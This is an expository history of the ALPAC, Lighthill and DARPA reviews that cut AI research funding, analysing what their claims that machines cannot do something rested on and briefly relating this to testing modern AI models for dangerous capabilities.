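# Outside reviews that ended AI research programmes, and what they teach about testing AI for missing abilities

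## Three reviews, and what it can mean to say that machines cannot do something

Governments have funded much of the research on artificial intelligence since the 1950s, and the funding bodies have occasionally asked people other than the researchers whether the work is making progress. An *outside assessment* is a judgment of a research field or system by people who do not build it, made to help an organisation decide something about it. Three remain important in the history of AI because each was unfavourable and funding fell afterwards. They concerned machine translation in the United States (1966), artificial intelligence in Britain (1973) and, in the late 1980s, a large computing programme at DARPA, the advanced research agency of the US Department of Defense.

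The American case began in October 1963, when the director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise on the computer processing of language. Federal agencies had by then funded such work, mostly machine translation, for about a decade, and their spending came to about $20 million. John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee. The Academy's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is usually called ALPAC, after the committee's initials. The committee saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended support for linguistics as a science and for practical ways of making translation faster and cheaper. The government later cut its spending on machine translation sharply.

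Britain's Science Research Council, a public funding body, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, the Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, for a view from outside the field. Lighthill spent two months on the subject, or thirty-nine whole days according to the expenses that Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in Lighthill's papers. He saw respectable progress in automation for specific purposes and in computer models of the nervous system. He thought the research meant to connect the two, which he labelled "building robots", was failing. The Council published his survey with comments by four other scientists in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). British academics and the Council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes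 that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly.

The DARPA case has no single report behind it. Between 1983 and 1993 the agency spent an extra $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme meant to produce machine intelligence by advancing chips, computer architecture and AI software together. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the judgment came from a newcomer inside the agency, Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University. He took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987, toured the laboratories and made the AI researchers justify their funding. The agency's leadership pressed for cuts and Congress wanted to see products. Within two years the office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million to less than $31 million. A self-driving land vehicle, one of the programme's three original applications, lost its funding, and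 the programme gradually gave way to a successor devoted to high-performance computing. Schwartz fits the definition of an outside assessor only loosely, because he controlled the budget he was judging and had earlier applied to the same programme for money to build a parallel computer.

An *AI winter* is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after high expectations. The phrase was already in use in 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel discussion among AI researchers with it. *AI Magazine* printed the discussion a year later (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). In McDermott's worst case, Strategic Computing would collapse within five years because its autonomous vehicles failed to roll. Japan's government would then give up its own computing programme, the start-up companies would fail, and everybody would hurry to rename their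 projects. He did not think this very likely. Histories of the field usually place one winter in the 1970s and another around the end of the 1980s.

### Four claims in one verdict

A winter is a fact about money and mood. It leaves open what the reviewers had claimed about the machines, and a sentence like "machine translation has failed" can carry at least four different claims about a task X:

- a claim about present performance: existing systems do not do X;
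- a claim about a limit of method: the present approach cannot reach X, however much work goes into it;
- a forecast: nobody will reach X by a given date;
- a claim about worth: X is not worth paying for.

Suppose a county archive has paid a laboratory for a program that transcribes handwritten eighteenth-century parish registers. The archive will accept at most one wrong word in a hundred. The program identifies one letter at a time by comparing each mark on the page with a store of known shapes. A reviewer examines the program and reports that it does not work.

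The reviewer may mean only that the program now gets one word in five wrong. This can be true even if everything else looks promising. Perhaps the laboratory has given the program too few sample pages, more pages would bring the same method up to standard in two years, and the archive has a million sheets that nobody has time to read.

Or the reviewer may mean that matching letters one at a time will never be good enough, because many letters in faded handwriting are ambiguous until the reader has guessed the whole word. That can be true even if a rival laboratory already sells a program that reads whole words and meets the standard. In that case, the archive should change suppliers rather than give up on automatic transcription.

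A forecast that no program will meet the standard within ten years can be correct even if the method is sound and the demand is real, because preparing enough sample pages might take twelve years. The forecast is the only one of these claims that implies another, since if it is correct, no program meets the standard now. Each of the other claims can be true on its own.

Last, the program may work perfectly and still be a waste of money, because volunteers transcribed the registers last winter for nothing.

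These claims call for different evidence, and different events can overturn them.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Present performance | A test of the best existing systems, on material like that of the real task, against a stated standard | A better system, or a better test of the same one |
| Limit of method | An account of why the method must fail, or measurements in which errors stop falling as data, computing power and effort grow | A way round the obstacle that keeps the method |
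| Forecast | Past rates of progress, a list of what is still missing, and some allowance for methods nobody has invented yet | An early success |
| Worth | Prices, demand and the cost of the alternatives | A change in any of these, even with no technical advance |

The limit of method is probably the hardest to support. Even a long record of failures could just mean that the method is young, and people can disagree for years about whether an altered version is still the same approach. Claims about worth are easier to settle, and a competent accountant can often do it for the present, but the result shows very little about what machines can do.

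Readers easily merge these claims, as the Academy foresaw in 1966. ALPAC had found that short-term work on practical translation was a poor use of money. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy committee that reviewed the ALPAC report, expected officials to read this as a judgment of the science as well. In a letter printed at the front of the report, he explained that Pierce had written a separate statement in favour of computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) because of "a fear that the committee report, read in isolation" might end support for that field too.

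### The claim that carried each verdict

All three reviews made more than one of these claims, but they did not lean on them equally.

ALPAC, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, based its recommendation mainly on whether machine translation was worth pursuing. It did report on present performance, stating flatly that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help. It also made a forecast, saying that nobody could guarantee machine translation would not arrive suddenly, but that its members thought this very unlikely. It did not claim that the task was beyond machines, and it printed the opinion of Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, who agreed that uncorrected machine output was useless at the time but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. The deciding factor was that the supply of translators exceeded the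 demand. The committee saw no sense in trying to meet "some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation", and added that its attitude might have been different had there been a pressing need. The same test results could therefore have supported a different recommendation in a country short of translators.

Lighthill based his case on a limit of method. He singled out the combinatorial explosion as the one general cause of the disappointments of the previous twenty-five years. The number of ways a program can combine items grows far faster than the number of items. Ten items can be arranged in about 3.6 million different orders, and twenty in more than two billion billion. A program that solves a problem by searching through combinations may therefore work well on a table top with a few coloured blocks but fail in a warehouse, and a computer a thousand times faster will hardly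 change that. Lighthill called this "a general obstacle" to building a self-organising system on a large base of knowledge.

An argument of that form applies to more cases than test results do. If it is right, success on small problems gives no reason to expect success on large ones, and a reviewer can admire a program and still dismiss its promise, as Lighthill did with the best language program of his day. If it is wrong, or applies only to some methods, the error affects just as many cases. Lighthill also made a forecast, which he declined to extend past 2000, and he offered no costed recommendations. Whether the research was worth doing may have mattered more to him than the text shows. Agar argues that Lighthill's criticism rested on his lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems.

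At DARPA, the case against AI rested mainly on priorities and missed targets. Schwartz believed that AI was possible in theory, but that computers were still too slow for it and the basic ideas were missing. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which is clearly a claim about method. But the money moved because of how AI compared with other technologies. As Roland and Shiman describe his thinking, DARPA's budget was small beside industry's, so the agency should fund technologies that were already advancing. In the late 1980s that meant parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors. This is a claim about relative worth, since AI could have progressed steadily and still lost to something that was progressing faster. Strategic Computing had also promised machine intelligence within a decade and did not deliver it, which gave critics a simple claim about present performance.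 The two sides did not always argue about the same claim. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed Schwartz three years of measured improvement, he replied that he saw no new ideas.

### From whole fields to single systems

Developers now test new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. Developers and governments then relax or impose safeguards based partly on which abilities the tests don't find. In 1966 or 1973, wrongly concluding that machines could not do something put a field's funding at risk, but the same mistake about a model today may put a dangerous system into use without the precautions it needs.

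A *finding of absence* is a conclusion that a system, or a whole field's methods, cannot do a stated thing. It goes further than a claim about present performance. The archive's program got one word in five wrong, but whether it could have done better depends on what help it had. A *capability* is what a system can do under the best conditions someone could realistically give it, as opposed to what it did in one test. A *capability evaluation* is a test of whether an AI system has a given capability. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out a system's best performance through prompts (the instructions they give it), tools, training, time and computing budget.

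Suppose the archive's testers go back with sharper scans and a list of local surnames, and let the program read each page twice. Errors fall from one word in five to one in thirty, though the program hasn't changed. The first test had measured the testers' effort as well as the program's ability, and a reviewer who wrote "cannot" after that test could not have known how much of the failure was due to each.

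The definition of a capability depends on the word "realistically", and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as realistic. ALPAC was explicit about what it would count. The committee defined machine translation as going from source text to useful translated text with no human translating or editing, so it excluded the services then in operation, where people corrected the output. It was also unimpressed by machines' excellent results on simple or specially selected sentences, since nobody needed those translated. Both decisions look defensible, but they shaped the finding. If the committee had allowed human correction, or had taken easy sentences as the task, it would have had to report that machine translation existed. A finding that machines lack an ability is therefore very hard to check unless it specifies the task and the permitted help.

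The last term, *calibration*, is the match between how confident a person's claims are and how often they prove true. If a reviewer calls twenty developments "very unlikely", meaning a chance of one in twenty, and one of them happens, the reviewer is well calibrated. If seven happen, the reviewer was overconfident. A single forecast can hardly show which kind of reviewer made it. A reviewer who writes that a system "cannot" do something should almost never turn out to be wrong. Writing that it "did not do so in this test, with these tools and this much time" claims far less and needs far less evidence.

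## The ALPAC report on machine translation, 1966

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. They had built the system to handle only a restricted set of sentences, and its output included "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." The historian John Hutchins writes in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (2014) that the demonstration was impressive enough to bring massive funding in the United States and inspire projects around the world. Over the next ten years, researchers kept predicting breakthroughs but also kept running into problems of meaning that they had no straightforward way to solve. By 1964, the American agencies funding the work had grown worried about the lack of progress.

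The three agencies that requested ALPAC's advice had already set up a joint group to coordinate their spending. The committee first met in April 1964. Pierce's colleagues on it included John Carroll of Harvard, a psychologist, Alan Perlis, who worked on artificial intelligence, and two linguists, Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett. Hockett resigned before the writing began. The only members who had done research on machine translation were David Hays of the RAND Corporation and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, both had become disillusioned with the field and left it by the time the committee met.

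Witnesses at four meetings between June 1964 and March 1965 included translators, officials and several active researchers. The National Academy of Sciences report lists no witnesses from the Georgetown project, although the committee used that project's difficulties as evidence.

The committee recognised two possible grounds for supporting the research. It might be challenging science that was broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it might clearly promise early savings, better performance or a way to meet an operational need. The members decided that much of the work had a practical aim, and they judged machine translation only on the second ground. This excluded the effect on linguistics, which they considered large and called by far the most important outcome of the work. Ten years earlier, most linguists had believed that ordinary sentences were grammatically unambiguous. They learned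 otherwise from programs that listed every possible analysis of a sentence.

The ALPAC report judged machine translation by its practical payoff. It found that the United States already had enough translators. Machine output was slow to read unless a human corrected it, and correction made it more expensive than ordinary translation. The report also found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

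By May 1965, Pierce had written a draft, ALPAC's *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing* (1965), that contained the verdict on prospects and nearly all the recommendations. The draft describes the paragraphs below as typical of machine output, but in their place is a note to fill in some recent examples. The committee had heard all its witnesses by then, so this is less damning than it looks. Still, the committee received some of the measurements in the final report after Pierce had drafted the conclusion they support.

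### The supply of translators

ALPAC's best-supported claim was that there was no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that sent documents to specialists working at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Forty-five information offices, most of them in government, had told a congressional committee that a lack of translators limited their work. ALPAC questioned them again and received 25 replies. Nine clearly said they had been short of translators, but seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. Agencies could solve the lack of posts by creating more, so it was not a reason to fund research on machine translation.

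The committee suspected that the government was translating too much. In a 1962 study, referees for American journals read translated Soviet papers as if they were ordinary submissions. They would have accepted 31 percent of the papers from a physiology journal and 23 percent from a biophysics journal, but 76 percent from a cancer journal.

All this shows that supply met demand at the existing price and speed, but not quite that there was no need. One federal programme paid for translations abroad with foreign currency from the sale of surplus crops, and demand for them was five times what the programme could supply. ALPAC dismissed this on the grounds that people have an insatiable appetite for anything free. That is a fair reply to claims of a shortage, but it also implies that very cheap machine translation might have found readers who would never have paid the usual rate.

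A research organisation in the Defense Department also told the committee that slow responses to its special requests had hampered its work. ALPAC's draft had denied that existing translation services were too slow, but the final report dropped the denial and found considerable room for improvement. Machine translation as the Air Force ran it did not solve the problem. An average document took 109 days to get through the Air Force's system, with much of the delay in editing and production, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

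Hutchins criticises the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, who mainly needed translations of Russian documents, and for overlooking commerce and industry. The narrow scope was reasonable for a report to the three federal agencies that had requested it. But a surplus of Russian translators in Washington doesn't show what a multinational company or a multilingual country might need.

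### The quality of the output

In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown's researchers tried to produce useful translations and found that people had to correct the output, a step called *post-editing*. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division also post-edited the output of the translation system it had run since early 1964. One company told ALPAC that it planned a commercial service with post-editing. Witnesses from two others, IBM and Bunker-Ramo, said they would advise their employers not to offer one.

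To show what uncorrected output looked like, the committee printed four systems' translations of passages from a Russian article on space biology. The Air Force system turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, had essentially the Georgetown system, which listed "the maritime piglets" among the experimental animals because the Russian name for a guinea pig means a little sea pig. ALPAC did not mention, as Hutchins points out, that only these two systems were fully operational and the others were experimental prototypes. The omission was unfair to the prototypes but hardly changes the finding, since both mistakes quoted here come from the operational systems.

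Error counts support the same conclusion. A study from IBM's research centre found between 14 and 36 corrections per hundred words in four machine-translated articles. Many corrections to machine translations were trivial. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little classified 7,573 of them, and almost a fifth were for missing grammatical articles such as "the".

The report's weak point is its evidence about users. ALPAC knew of two attempts to give analysts unedited machine translations, and neither had satisfied the analysts. By then Georgetown's system was also running at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at Euratom's laboratory in Italy, but the committee heard no witness from either. Hutchins writes that the operational systems of the period met many recipients' need for quick information, although the quality was poor.

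### How slowly people read it

Carroll ran the committee's main experiment, reported in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966). He compared six English versions of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by machines, using 144 sentences taken at random from four passages. Eighteen Harvard science students who knew no Russian rated each sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. They then read a careful translation of the same sentence and rated how much it added to what they had understood. If it added a lot, the first version must have lost or distorted the meaning. Eighteen readers of Russian did the same, but with the original Russian sentence in place of the careful translation. No rater saw the same sentence in more than one version.

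The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Both groups spent about twice as long on the machine sentences.

Each human translation beat each machine translation by a statistically significant margin, and that result is hard to dispute. But the scores for individual sentences overlapped. One Russian sentence said that by no means every machine is an automaton. The published human translation wrongly had "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton". One program produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", which is clumsy but keeps the meaning. The students found that the careful translation added much less to the program's version than to the published one.

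The doubled reading time is a less reliable figure. Carroll presented the sentences one at a time in random order, and the recorded time included both reading each sentence and choosing its rating. A physicist reading a whole article can use the surrounding text and doesn't have to rate each sentence.

Orr and Small (1967), in *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*, used a test much closer to ordinary reading. ALPAC relied on their preliminary report, dated June 1965. Orr and Small gave complete journal articles to 384 graduate students in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering. Each student read some articles in a human translation, some in the Air Force system's raw output and some in post-edited output, and answered multiple-choice questions with the text at hand. The questions referred to numbered paragraphs, so the students had much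 less searching to do.

Physics students answered 84 percent of the questions correctly with the human translation and 76 percent with the raw machine output, a drop of about a tenth. They took 27 percent longer with the raw output, which ALPAC reported as working 21 percent more slowly. The committee also stated that their comprehension was 29 percent lower. This is misleading because the 29 percent is the drop in correct answers per ten minutes, which includes the lost speed that ALPAC had just reported separately.

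Orr and Small's published article called the raw translations "surprisingly good" and suggested that teaching people to read such output might be cheaper than correcting it. ALPAC reported the losses but neither of these points.

### The cost of a reader's time

Raw output was cheap to produce, so the committee had to ask whether the saving was worth the extra reading time. It used a simple equation for the saving *S* on every 1,000 words:

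S = CH − CM − WN(TM − TH)

| Symbol | Meaning | ALPAC's figure |
|---|---|---|
| CH | Cost of human translation, per 1,000 words | $21.60 |
| CM | Cost of raw machine translation, per 1,000 words | $7.63 |
| W | Cost of a reader's time, per hour | $10 |
| N | Number of readers | varies |
| TH | Hours to read 1,000 words of human translation | 0.08 |
| TM | Hours to read 1,000 words of raw output | 0.16 |

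Raw machine output saves $13.97 per 1,000 words ($21.60 − $7.63) before anyone reads it. Each reader then wastes 0.08 hours, which costs 80 cents, so the machine still saves 37 cents with 17 readers but loses 43 cents with 18. One agency made 175 copies of about nine translations in ten. If each copy had one reader, raw output would lose about $126 per 1,000 words.

The value of 0.16 hours assumes Carroll's doubled reading time. ALPAC could instead have used the 21 percent slowdown that it also cited. The following recalculation is not in its report. If the slowdown means 21 percent more time, each reader loses about 17 cents' worth of time and the break-even point moves to about 83 readers. If it means 27 percent more time, as the published tables show, the figures are about 22 cents and 64 readers. Both break-even points are still below 175 readers, so human translation remains cheaper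 for widely distributed documents, but the loss from using the machine falls from $126 per 1,000 words to between $15 and $24.

The committee made some minor errors, such as dividing $12,000 by 220 working days and getting $60 instead of $54.55. It made a more important error by combining translation costs per 1,000 Russian words with reading times per 1,000 English words, since 1,000 Russian words come to about 1,350 in English. Correcting this would lower all the break-even points by about a quarter, which would help ALPAC's case.

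A larger problem is that nobody had established how many people read a translation. Some copies may have gone unread, and the committee itself recommended research "to guard against production of translations that are never read". On ALPAC's assumptions, raw machine output would have been cheaper only if fewer than one copy in ten found a reader. On Orr and Small's published times, the threshold is roughly one in three. The equation also leaves out the harm from misunderstanding a text, which would count against the machine, and the benefit of getting the translation sooner, which might count in the machine's favour.

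### Correcting the output first

The Air Force's post-edited machine translations cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words before overheads. Its own staff translators cost $40, outside contractors $33 and the Joint Publications Research Service $21.60. Machine translation was therefore cheaper than the staff translators but more expensive than the other two options. The committee had a good argument for sending the Air Force's documents to the cheapest service, but that was also an argument against using the Air Force's human translators. Most of the $36 went on human work, with 31 percent spent on post-editing and 40 percent on putting the pages back together.

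The National Academy of Sciences report also describes a small trial in which 23 translators translated one excerpt from the cybernetics book and post-edited a machine version of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one placed it between easier and the same. But the four fastest translators were 34 percent slower when they post-edited, while the four slowest were 37 percent faster. A manager could reasonably conclude that post-editing should be left to slow translators.

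In the main text, ALPAC reported that post-editing took as long as translation. It also quoted a long complaint from *Physics Today*, in which Robert Beyer said that learning Russian would not be much harder than learning the machine's version of English. Hutchins objects that the committee emphasised the negative side of an inconclusive study, and he seems right.

The evidence on the quality of finished translations was weaker still. Seven editors ranked five translations from the Joint Publications Research Service and five from the Air Force. The Research Service's translations ranked higher, but Carroll tested the difference and could not rule out chance. Almost all the editors put the same document last, a rough draft by a human translator. The report's main text gives the ranking but omits Carroll's result.

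### The forecast

These studies measured the systems of the mid-1960s. They could show that machine translation was not worth buying at the time, but the committee also had to assess its prospects. To do so, it had Georgetown's eight years of work without a usable product and the opinion of Yngve, the MIT researcher. He wrote that the field had met "a semantic barrier" and that machines would translate adequately only when they could understand what they were translating. He thought nobody knew how soon researchers would acquire the knowledge they needed.

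The committee also invited readers to compare the four samples of 1964–65 with sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins considers this perhaps a major flaw in its method. The later systems had to translate unprepared scientific prose with dictionaries that nobody had updated for it, whereas the demonstration system only had to translate sentences its builders had planned for. ALPAC did state that the 1954 text was simple or selected, and its main point, that early successes of this kind had misled people, is sound. But a reader could easily conclude that the machines had got worse in ten years, which the comparison does not support.

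A proper test of progress would have compared successive versions of one system on the same text. Carroll's scale suited this, and in his summary for the committee he proposed using it to track machine translations as they improved. ALPAC had only one round of measurements, so it could not know whether quality was rising quickly, slowly or not at all. The members had good grounds for thinking that nobody could predict when useful machine translation would arrive, but much less evidence for their claim that its sudden arrival was very unlikely.

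Although Hutchins criticises the ALPAC report, he defends the committee's scepticism. He agrees that the quality of machine translation was undoubtedly poor and did not appear to justify the level of funding. He also thinks the committee was right that translators needed better tools and that computational linguistics needed more basic research.

### Recommendations and money

ALPAC's practical recommendations covered how to measure quality, what causes delays and how computers could help human translators. It particularly liked a system at a West German military agency in Mannheim, which printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In the agency's own trial, which involved only four translators, those without the glossary needed 66 percent more time on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors. The committee rated such systems "excellent" in its table of costs and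 quality and estimated their cost from the savings their operators expected, although it had been much harder on the claims for machine translation.

The best-known number in the report is the $20 million that the government had spent on machine translation research. The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, one of the report's appendices, lists spending of $19.8 million, though ALPAC admitted that each sponsor decided for itself what to count. Hutchins thinks that American research on machine translation really received about $12–13 million. He objects to counting three conferences, ALPAC's own $59,000, a research unit in Cambridge, England, and $1.36 million for work at the University of Pennsylvania that people at the time did not regard as directly related. These items total only about $1.6 million. Most of his correction depends on the Air Force's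 $9.6 million, up to two thirds of which may have gone on computer equipment. His figure is also an estimate, because the appendix has only yearly totals for the Air Force. Even $12–13 million is about what the government spent on all its translation in a year.

The report appeared in November 1966. Hutchins writes that it brought a "virtual end" to American research on machine translation for over a decade, though in his earlier article he warned against exaggerating its effect. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. But the National Academies list includes new grants in May and June 1965 of $294,000 to Yngve, by then at Chicago, and $244,000 to Wayne State University. These grants suggest that ALPAC cut off work that would otherwise have continued, even if it did not start the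 decline.

Some projects survived the report. Wayne State's continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. The Air Force also kept paying for development. *Report on Optimization of Russian-English Machine Translation System* (Toma, Kozlik and Perwin, 1972) describes twelve months of work under one contract to improve Systran, which the Air Force had installed in 1970. Peter Toma had earlier founded the company behind one of the two prototypes in ALPAC's samples, and Hutchins believes this prototype was a forerunner of Systran.

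The report damaged the field's reputation more widely than its funding. According to Hutchins, it convinced the public and other scientists that machine translation had failed or would probably never be useful, and for years researchers considered an interest in it almost shameful. Lighthill relied on the ALPAC report when he surveyed artificial intelligence in 1973.

In his separate statement on computational linguistics, Pierce, ALPAC's chairman, proposed that the National Science Foundation support four or five centres at $600,000 to $700,000 a year each, or $2.5 to $3 million a year in all. He argued that some of the work had to be large in scale because small experiments with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive". The proposed budget was more than the roughly $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation and related work, so he was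 asking to change the purpose of the spending rather than reduce it. The Academy committee that reviewed the report sent his statement to the Foundation for information, but noted that it had not weighed the proposal against the Foundation's other programmes. The Foundation was therefore not obliged to fund the centres, and neither of Hutchins's histories records that it did.

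## The Lighthill report on artificial intelligence, 1973

On 20 September 1971 Sir Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council, wrote to Lighthill about artificial intelligence. Britain had two main AI research groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh was pressing for an American computer, the DEC-10, which most AI researchers in the United States used. Agar, who worked from Lighthill's papers, concludes that the council influenced the report from an early stage, although the report looked independent.

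The senior researchers at Edinburgh had also fallen out. Donald Michie, who started a research group there in 1963, wanted to find principles for designing intelligent robots. He later recruited the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who were more interested in using computers to model human thought. Alan Bundy, then a research assistant at Edinburgh, told Archives of IT that meetings had been "riotous". Gregory left in 1970, and Jim Howe took over his group. According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), the council responded to news of the discord by asking Lighthill to review the field.

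Lighthill submitted his survey in March 1972 and charged £491.40 for his time. The version the council published in 1973 leaves out his specific comments on British research. The same volume contains a long reply by Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, and shorter comments by Longuet-Higgins, Michie and Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory. Sutherland and Needham both said they were not experts in AI.

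Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers. Lighthill listed them as sources only because he had read their work. American research was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. Michie also objected to how Lighthill had treated Edinburgh's robot. His account of Lighthill's visit changed, but in both versions Lighthill never watched the robot work. In 1973 Michie implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) wrote that Lighthill did ask to see the robot, but did not want anyone to run or explain it.

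### Three kinds of research

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its researchers' ultimate aims. Category A, advanced automation, was work meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, recognising speech or proving theorems. Category C was computer modelling of the central nervous system, which could help biologists and psychologists test their theories. He thought automation belonged with engineering and computer science, and modelling the nervous system with the life sciences.

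The B in Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so the term covered a chess program but not a machine for packing parcels. Category B researchers worked on coordinating a mechanical hand with a camera, interpreting pictures, using language and solving common-sense problems. They usually kept to a small artificial world, such as a table top with coloured blocks. Lighthill tentatively suggested that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work.

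The council had a reason to support AI as one field only if category B worked as a bridge between automation and brain modelling. Otherwise, it could fund those two separately and drop the rest.

The boundaries between A, B and C were unclear. Sutherland called Lighthill's definition of B vague. He noted that Lighthill had put an Edinburgh group in C, but that under his own preferred definition all the Edinburgh work belonged in A or B. In his review of the report, John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, placed computer chess in A, although Lighthill had discussed it under B. McCarthy still called the division "eccentric" in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990). Agar found a likely source for the division in a report that Michie had written for the council. Michie had drawn computer science and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell, joined by a bridge with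 a question mark on it.

Lighthill's case against category B went roughly as follows:

- AI researchers had promised far more than they had delivered.
- Their programs worked well only when people had built in detailed knowledge of the particular problem.
- General methods, which did without such knowledge, ran into the combinatorial explosion.
- General-purpose programs were therefore "as remote as ever", and research on them could not hold the field together.

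### Promises and results

Lighthill wrote that no part of AI had yet produced the impact researchers had once promised. Respected scientists had nevertheless written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check such predictions against the record of earlier ones.

Lighthill also compared AI with ordinary engineering. Smith's Aviation had built an automatic landing system by classical methods, and it landed aircraft more safely than pilots did. The regulator had demanded convincing evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. By contrast, he considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted".

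Sutherland replied that the wilder forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of the work. He did not expect a handful of scientists to match in twenty-five years what evolution had taken a million years to produce. Lighthill had claimed that most workers in the field admitted to disappointment. Sutherland denied that the leading researchers were disenchanted, and recommended a visit to MIT. Lighthill gave no count and cited hardly any papers, so readers could not check who was right.

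McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974) explained that the automatic landing system worked because radio signals fixed the aircraft's position relative to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. An aircraft landing without radio on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would need AI. McCarthy admitted that AI was nowhere near ready for problems this difficult. He also conceded that some researchers had invented general schemes for intelligent behaviour and used them to predict progress by specific dates, and that they had been wrong.

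Lighthill had good reason to distrust the new forecasts, since people who have been overconfident for twenty years are probably still overconfident. But their broken promises are evidence about the forecasters, not about whether the field was hopeless or merely slow, since either kind of field could have led to the same broken promises.

### Knowledge that people supplied

Lighthill's best example of a successful program was DENDRAL, which works out the possible structures of a chemical from measurements of its fragments. He credited its success to the detailed chemical knowledge its builders had put into it. He saw the same pattern in chess, where the best programs played at the level of an English county club player. They looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that people had built from their own experience. In Lighthill's opinion, the machine added speed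 and reliability to intelligence that people had supplied.

In AI research, a *heuristic* is a rule of thumb for guiding a search. Needham gave the example of looking for a letter from the council in the file marked with the council's initials. The letter might be somewhere else, but the rule usually saves searching the whole office. Lighthill used the word more narrowly, for knowledge that a program's builders had taken from human experience. He considered the dependence on heuristics a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI.

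Sutherland thought this was irrelevant. In his view, a good heuristic expresses a deep understanding of a subject, and one aim of basic research was to find out how to put that understanding into a program, whoever supplied it. McCarthy added that representing knowledge in a computer was itself very difficult, and that most AI researchers expected to make progress on representation before programs could acquire much knowledge for themselves.

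McCarthy also corrected Lighthill on chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually lost because they failed to examine the right line of play, and less often because they misjudged a position. The first chess programmers had made the same mistake as Lighthill. *Outline of Debate Presentation* (McCarthy, 1973), a set of notes for a televised debate, gives this as an example of why the field needed experiments. Chess research had therefore discovered something about searching in general. The correction does less to weaken Lighthill's broader point, because people had also written the rules for choosing which moves to examine.

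Needham, who broadly agreed with Lighthill, asked whether any general principles govern the use of heuristics. If they do, a researcher can learn something from a chess program that will help with chemistry. He knew of one, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael that gives the conditions under which a search guided by estimates is certain to find the shortest route. He doubted there were many more but did not rule it out.

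### The combinatorial explosion

Suppose a program has 30 options at every step and has to examine every possible sequence. The number of sequences is 30 to the power of the number of steps, or depth. The table compares this with a program whose heuristic discards all but 5 options at each step.

| Steps ahead | Sequences with 30 options | Sequences with 5 options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 25 |
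| 4 | 810,000 | 625 |
| 8 | 656,100,000,000 | 390,625 |

A computer that checks a million sequences a second can look four steps ahead in less than a second, but it needs more than seven days to look eight steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two steps further in the same time. Lighthill therefore expected little help from better hardware.

With the heuristic, the original computer finishes eight steps in less than half a second. The heuristic only postpones the explosion, since twenty steps would still take about three years, but many useful problems may not need that many. If the heuristic discards the winning move, the program will never find it, however fast the computer is.

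Sutherland and McCarthy both protested that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. McCarthy pointed out that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. They were right about the history, but Lighthill had already considered heuristics. He accepted that they worked and objected that each one depended on human knowledge of a particular kind of problem. A general-purpose program would need such knowledge about almost everything, and he expected the explosion to return as the program tried to find and combine the relevant pieces.

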